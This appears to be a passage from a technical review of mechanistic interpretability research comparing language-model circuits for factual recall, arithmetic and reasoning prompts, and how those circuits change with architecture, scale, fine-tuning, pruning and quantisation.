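Joining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. On the task of copying a string and then repeating its last symbol, the "repeat" circuit was 6% accurate and the "reverse" circuit was 0% accurate, but the combined circuit was 78% accurate. It was worse at reversing strings, with 10% accuracy compared with 96% for the "reverse" circuit alone.

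The new ability was to return the original string with one extra symbol, which isn't what repeating a string and then reversing it would produce. So even if the circuits for "Dallas is in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is" could together answer the Dallas question, that alone wouldn't prove that the model performs the two hops in order.

The "copy" circuit scored 0.64 for swapping when averaged over whole strings, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different outputs. Most of the higher score came from symbols that are the same in both answers.

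### Recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, claim the result that would matter most here, a double dissociation between recalling facts and reasoning. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt, then disabled those associated with each. Accuracy changed as follows:

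| Disabled parts | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

The pattern fits a double dissociation exactly, but the evidence for it is weak. The dataset had 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so one answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points, more than any of the small effects in the table. If the large effects are in percentage points, each amounts to about four or five answers. A test with several hundred prompts could easily give a different result.

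The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families. But the experimental setup used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral among the models to study in future, so the results should count as evidence about one model.

Fartale and colleagues' account of the layers is also inconsistent. They say that early layers mainly support recall and that later ones, from layer 17, support reasoning. But their table of consistently specialised layers assigns only layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning, and it assigns layers 17, 19 and 25 to recall.

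They identified specialised layers from measures such as activation size and how widely attention was spread, which can differ between any two sets of texts. 74% of all attention heads counted as specialised, which suggests that the measures respond to much more than the difference between recall and reasoning. Some reasoning prompts were linguistics puzzles with example sentences in a language such as Chickasaw, while a typical recall prompt asked for the capital of France.

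The other reasoning prompts have a different problem. One gives two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by the question of which continent Paris is in. Because both facts are supplied, it is closer to a syllogism than to the Dallas question. The model could answer without combining them, either by copying the answer from the prompt or by recalling it, since it very likely learned it in training. Even a reliable dissociation on these prompts could therefore come from a difference between retrieving facts and taking information from the prompt.

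### Evidence from weights and directions

Two other studies from 2025 divide the tasks without extracting circuits. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and other researchers removed the low-curvature part of language models' weights, which made the models much less able to recite memorised text. Curvature measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. Directions that matter for many kinds of text tend to have high average curvature, while those that matter for only a few examples tend to have low curvature.

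The edit also harmed arithmetic and factual recall, but it largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions whose answers were in the prompt. By this measure, "36+59=" belongs with "The capital of Texas is" rather than with the syllogism. This fits the lookup-table features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition. It doesn't contradict Stolfo and colleagues' findings, since arithmetic and recall could both depend on narrowly used weights in different layers.

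However, the result is a dissociation in only one direction. Arithmetic and factual recall need an exact answer, so they may simply be easier to disrupt than the tasks on which performance held up.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found a direction in the residual stream that separates reasoning questions from questions that rely on memory. Moving activations along it changed how well models did on reasoning tasks. This suggests that models represent which kind of question they are given, or something closely related. The result doesn't show that separate circuits answer the two kinds, because the same components could work differently depending on the activations along this direction.

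### Which pairs researchers have compared

Of the six possible pairs of these prompt kinds, only recall and addition have had something close to a direct comparison of circuits, though the prompts also included other kinds of arithmetic. For the other five pairs, the closest evidence comes from substitute tasks or from model behaviour.

| Pair | Direct comparison of circuits? | Closest evidence |
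|---|---|---|
| Recall and addition | Yes, with mixed arithmetic | Stolfo and colleagues found the largest effects in different layers and positions. Hanna and colleagues found no especially high overlap in connections. Neither tested for a double dissociation. |
| Recall and two-hop | None found | Separate studies of each, mostly in different models. In *Circuit Compositions*, circuits for longer string operations could often do shorter ones. |
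| Recall and syllogism | None found | Hanna and colleagues compared capitals with tasks that select an item from the prompt. Fartale and colleagues compared recall with prompts that state their facts, but used only 60 prompts. |
| Addition and two-hop | None found | Only separate studies of each. |
| Addition and syllogism | None found | Li and Subramani compared addition with Boolean logic. Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic with retrieving a number from the prompt. |
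| Two-hop and syllogism | None found | *ImplicitHop* compared accuracy on chains of recalled facts and chains of supplied facts, without examining circuits. |

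## Using one prompt set to compare models

Researchers can also keep the prompts fixed and change the model. Suppose a compressed version of a model fails on "The capital of Texas is" but still completes "36+59=" and the syllogism. The compression has probably damaged something that recall depends on but the other two tasks don't. If the model became less reliable on all four kinds of prompt, the damage would more likely be to something general, such as how it processes the prompt.

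Researchers can't identify the damaged components from accuracy alone, and recall may simply be the most fragile of the four tasks. To find out what changed inside the model, they have to extract circuits from both versions and compare them.

### How to compare circuits between models

The first step in comparing two models is to match their accuracy. If one model answers 90% of two-hop prompts correctly and the other answers 40%, their circuits may differ only because the second model usually fails. Researchers can compare the models on just the prompts that both answer correctly, and also report the results for the full set.

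Next, researchers need to match the models' components by function. Head 10 in layer 11 suppresses the middle term in GPT-2 Medium, but there is no reason to expect the head in the same position in Llama to do the same. Without this matching, the Jaccard index is meaningless for two models that were trained separately.

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, did this for prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six of their models were at least 98% accurate. They used activation patching to find the most important attention heads, then checked whether each head's output separated "yes" prompts from "no" prompts when its layer's input did not. In the four Qwen models, heads with this role were in different layers:

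| Model | Layers in the model | Main heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1, 17.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5, 24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 |

These heads are all 61–67% of the way through their models, so relative depth is a better guide to their location than layer number. But in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the input to the most important head's layer already separated the two answers, and no head stood out as sharply. Equal accuracy on the same prompts therefore didn't mean the models used the same mechanism. The test for separation used only the two directions in which activations varied most, so it could have missed earlier signals in the Qwen models.

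Matching components between two models is easier when one is a fine-tuned or compressed version of the other, because both start from the same weights and the component numbering usually still applies.

The last step is to measure how much the circuit varies within one model. A difference between two models matters only if it is larger than the difference that resampling the prompts produces. These Jaccard indices are invented:

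| Kind of prompt | Same model, resampled prompts | Original and changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Two-hop | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Syllogism | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Resampling alone reduces the overlap for addition to 0.55, so an overlap of 0.52 is weak evidence of a change. Only recall and two-hop clearly changed. Both require the model to recall a capital, so a single change to that step could explain both results.

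### Architecture

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine where the head looks and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until accuracy on factual recall had fallen by 80%:

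| Model | Ablations needed, all facts the model knows | Ablations needed, facts all three models in the family know |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

The row for Pythia-6.9B shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. The model needed four ablations on the 357 facts it knew, but 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. The entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B is doubtful, because Venkatesh writes at one point in the text that the model needed eight ablations.

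One ablation also removes more in Qwen than in Pythia. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so ablating one set disables six heads. Counting ablations therefore exaggerates the difference between 1 and 50, but doesn't explain all of it.

A follow-up test seems to locate recall in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating attention there lowered recall accuracy by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 36.4% in the smallest Qwen model. Venkatesh attributes these figures in one place to ablating a single shared head and in another to ablating the whole layer, so it is unclear which experiment produced them.

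Removing attention in layer 0 could deprive later layers of the information they need for recall, so even if the figures are right, they don't show that these models store or retrieve facts in that layer. Attention in layer 0 runs before any MLP block, so it can move the word "France" but can't use anything an MLP block has retrieved about France.

The importance of layer 0 is also not specific to factual recall. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 0.6 was the most important for both factual recall and indirect object identification. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks shared a set of keys and values. Layer 0 may therefore do something necessary for nearly every prompt. Running the same ablation on addition prompts, syllogism prompts and ordinary text would be a simple test of this.

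*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reported that Qwen-type models rely on attention for recall. This makes Venkatesh's result more credible as a measure of importance, but it leaves the question of specificity open.

It is also uncertain whether grouped-query attention causes the concentration. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data and tokenizers, and Venkatesh used plain sentences for Pythia but a question-and-answer format for Qwen. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, but Bhardia and colleagues found no similarly dominant heads in them. Their task and method differed from Venkatesh's, but the concentration may have more to do with Qwen than with grouped-query attention.

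### Training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. Their four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a later year, choosing a pronoun and matching a verb to its subject. None tested factual recall or addition.

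They found that the heads doing a job can change while the overall method stays the same. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, yet the model could still do the task. To check whether the method had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the circuit by its share of the effect:

share = effect of ablating the heads with the expected role / effect of ablating all heads that could affect that step

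The shares stayed fairly stable, mostly above 50%, after the circuit had formed. This measure doesn't depend on head numbers, so researchers can use it to compare models of different sizes. The larger models used much the same steps, but they also had heads for detecting duplicate names, which Pythia-160M's circuit lacked.

Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations of 0.6–0.9 between model size and circuit size. A larger recall circuit in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model recalls facts in a new way.

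Later work suggests that the balance between the parts changes with scale. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied indirect object identification in six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and measured how far the rest of the model made up for the loss:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − repair

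Some of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit but lower it less when the signal for that name is weaker. Other components may also contribute more after the ablation. Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, repair added about 0.55, so the logit difference rose slightly. In the largest, repair added about 0.12, so the logit difference fell by about 0.38.

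An ablation test could therefore make these heads appear to matter only in the larger model, even though they contributed equally in both. Researchers comparing models of different sizes should remove the same amount of contribution from each, rather than the same number of heads, and report the repair separately.

Tigges and colleagues found that suppressing heads helped Pythia by lowering the wrong name's logit, while Gupta and colleagues found that they reduced Pythia's preference for the right name. The two studies used different tests to select these heads, so the label may not refer to the same heads in both.

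### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can improve a model without replacing the circuit it already uses. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied questions about which object is in a given box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then ran those same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with the other heads fixed at their average outputs:

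| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%. The original 72-head circuit did better in the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, than the whole of Llama-7B did, so fine-tuning had improved the existing heads. It had also added heads to the circuit. The circuits that Prakash and colleagues extracted directly from the two models had 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

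Prakash and colleagues then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it answered the same prompts. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned models' level. This is better evidence of what improved than a list of shared components, because it transfers the outputs of one group of heads at a time. But the MLP blocks ran normally, so the circuit comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed how the models use them.

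Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between a circuit's components. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits for five mathematical tasks from Pythia-1.4B and two other models at several stages of fine-tuning. In the tasks for which they compared rates of change, connections changed two to three times as much as components did. They argue that Prakash and colleagues, who reached a different conclusion, saw less change because their model could already do its task.

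Some of this difference between connections and components would occur anyway, because an MLP block with 50 connections in a circuit can lose 49 of them and still count as unchanged. Wang and colleagues measured how much circuits changed when they altered the data, but they reported this separately instead of using it as a baseline for the changes from fine-tuning.

The models also differed greatly in accuracy. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, Pythia-1.4B got 18.3% right before fine-tuning and 79.2% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. The circuit found before fine-tuning therefore mostly reproduces wrong answers. Restricting the comparison to problems the original model could solve would leave about 180 out of 1,000 test problems. If fine-tuning still changed the circuit more on these problems than resampling did, the case for rewiring would be much stronger.

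Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid comparing two circuits by modelling the change itself. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that other researchers had trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. For each layer, they trained a small transcoder T so that

original MLP block(x) + T(x) ≈ fine-tuned MLP block(x)

Each feature in T represents part of what fine-tuning changed. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning, such as those that promote "Wait". Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have added more subject knowledge than new ways of reasoning. This inference is loose because the number of features doesn't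 measure how much each one affects the answers.

Interventions gave firmer results for one group of features. Hu and colleagues removed about 5,600 features linked to words of hesitation. This more than halved response length, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

The same method could show which changes are active on "The capital of Texas is" and which on "36+59=". It would be less useful for the syllogism, because the transcoders model changes to MLP blocks but not to attention.

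### Compression

Factual recall seems to be more sensitive to compression than the ability to use information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reduced model size either by pruning, which removes weights, or by training a smaller model from the start. Reducing the size by more than 30% significantly harmed recall of facts from training, but models reduced by 60–70% largely kept the ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long text.

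If this holds for the four kinds of prompt, pruning should harm performance on the Texas and Dallas questions before the syllogism. But differences in task performance don't show how the circuits changed. Pruning might delete the components that store facts, or it might only weaken the signals that reach them.

According to the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), storing a reasoning model's weights with 8 bits each is nearly lossless, while 4 bits can cause substantial losses, especially on complex tasks. Heavy pruning does more damage. These benchmark results also don't identify the circuits that failed.

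*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examined GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, which has 26 known heads. The original model chose the right name 94.8% of the time. Pruning half of all attention heads based on the size of their weights removed the circuit's main output heads, and accuracy fell to 45.7%, close to guessing.

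Pruning 30% of MLP neurons left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7%. The heads that normally copy the right name now attended mostly to the wrong one. Checking only that the heads were still present would have wrongly suggested that the circuit was intact. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was also misleading. This model had better perplexity than one with 30% of its heads removed at random, even though the other model chose the right name more often.

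The explanation for the reversal is less certain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say their method removed the largest neurons, which the heads need to identify names, but when they describe the method, they say it removed those with the smallest weights. They also didn't retrain the models after pruning, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, can damage a circuit without an equal loss at the output. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the model compensated. The researchers deliberately used a poor method of quantisation, so the figures don't predict the effect of a good one. They also cite an earlier study that traced losses in factual recall after quantisation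 to particular neurons and layers. That study is closer to what the Texas prompt tests.

Prakash and colleagues' method of patching between models would be a good way to test why recall fails first. A researcher could run "The capital of Texas is" on the original and compressed models, then copy the original's MLP outputs at "Texas" into the compressed one. If the compressed model then produced "Austin", compression had probably damaged its ability to look up facts about Texas. If it produced "Austin" only after the researcher copied the outputs of later attention heads, it could probably still look up the fact but not move it to the end of the prompt.
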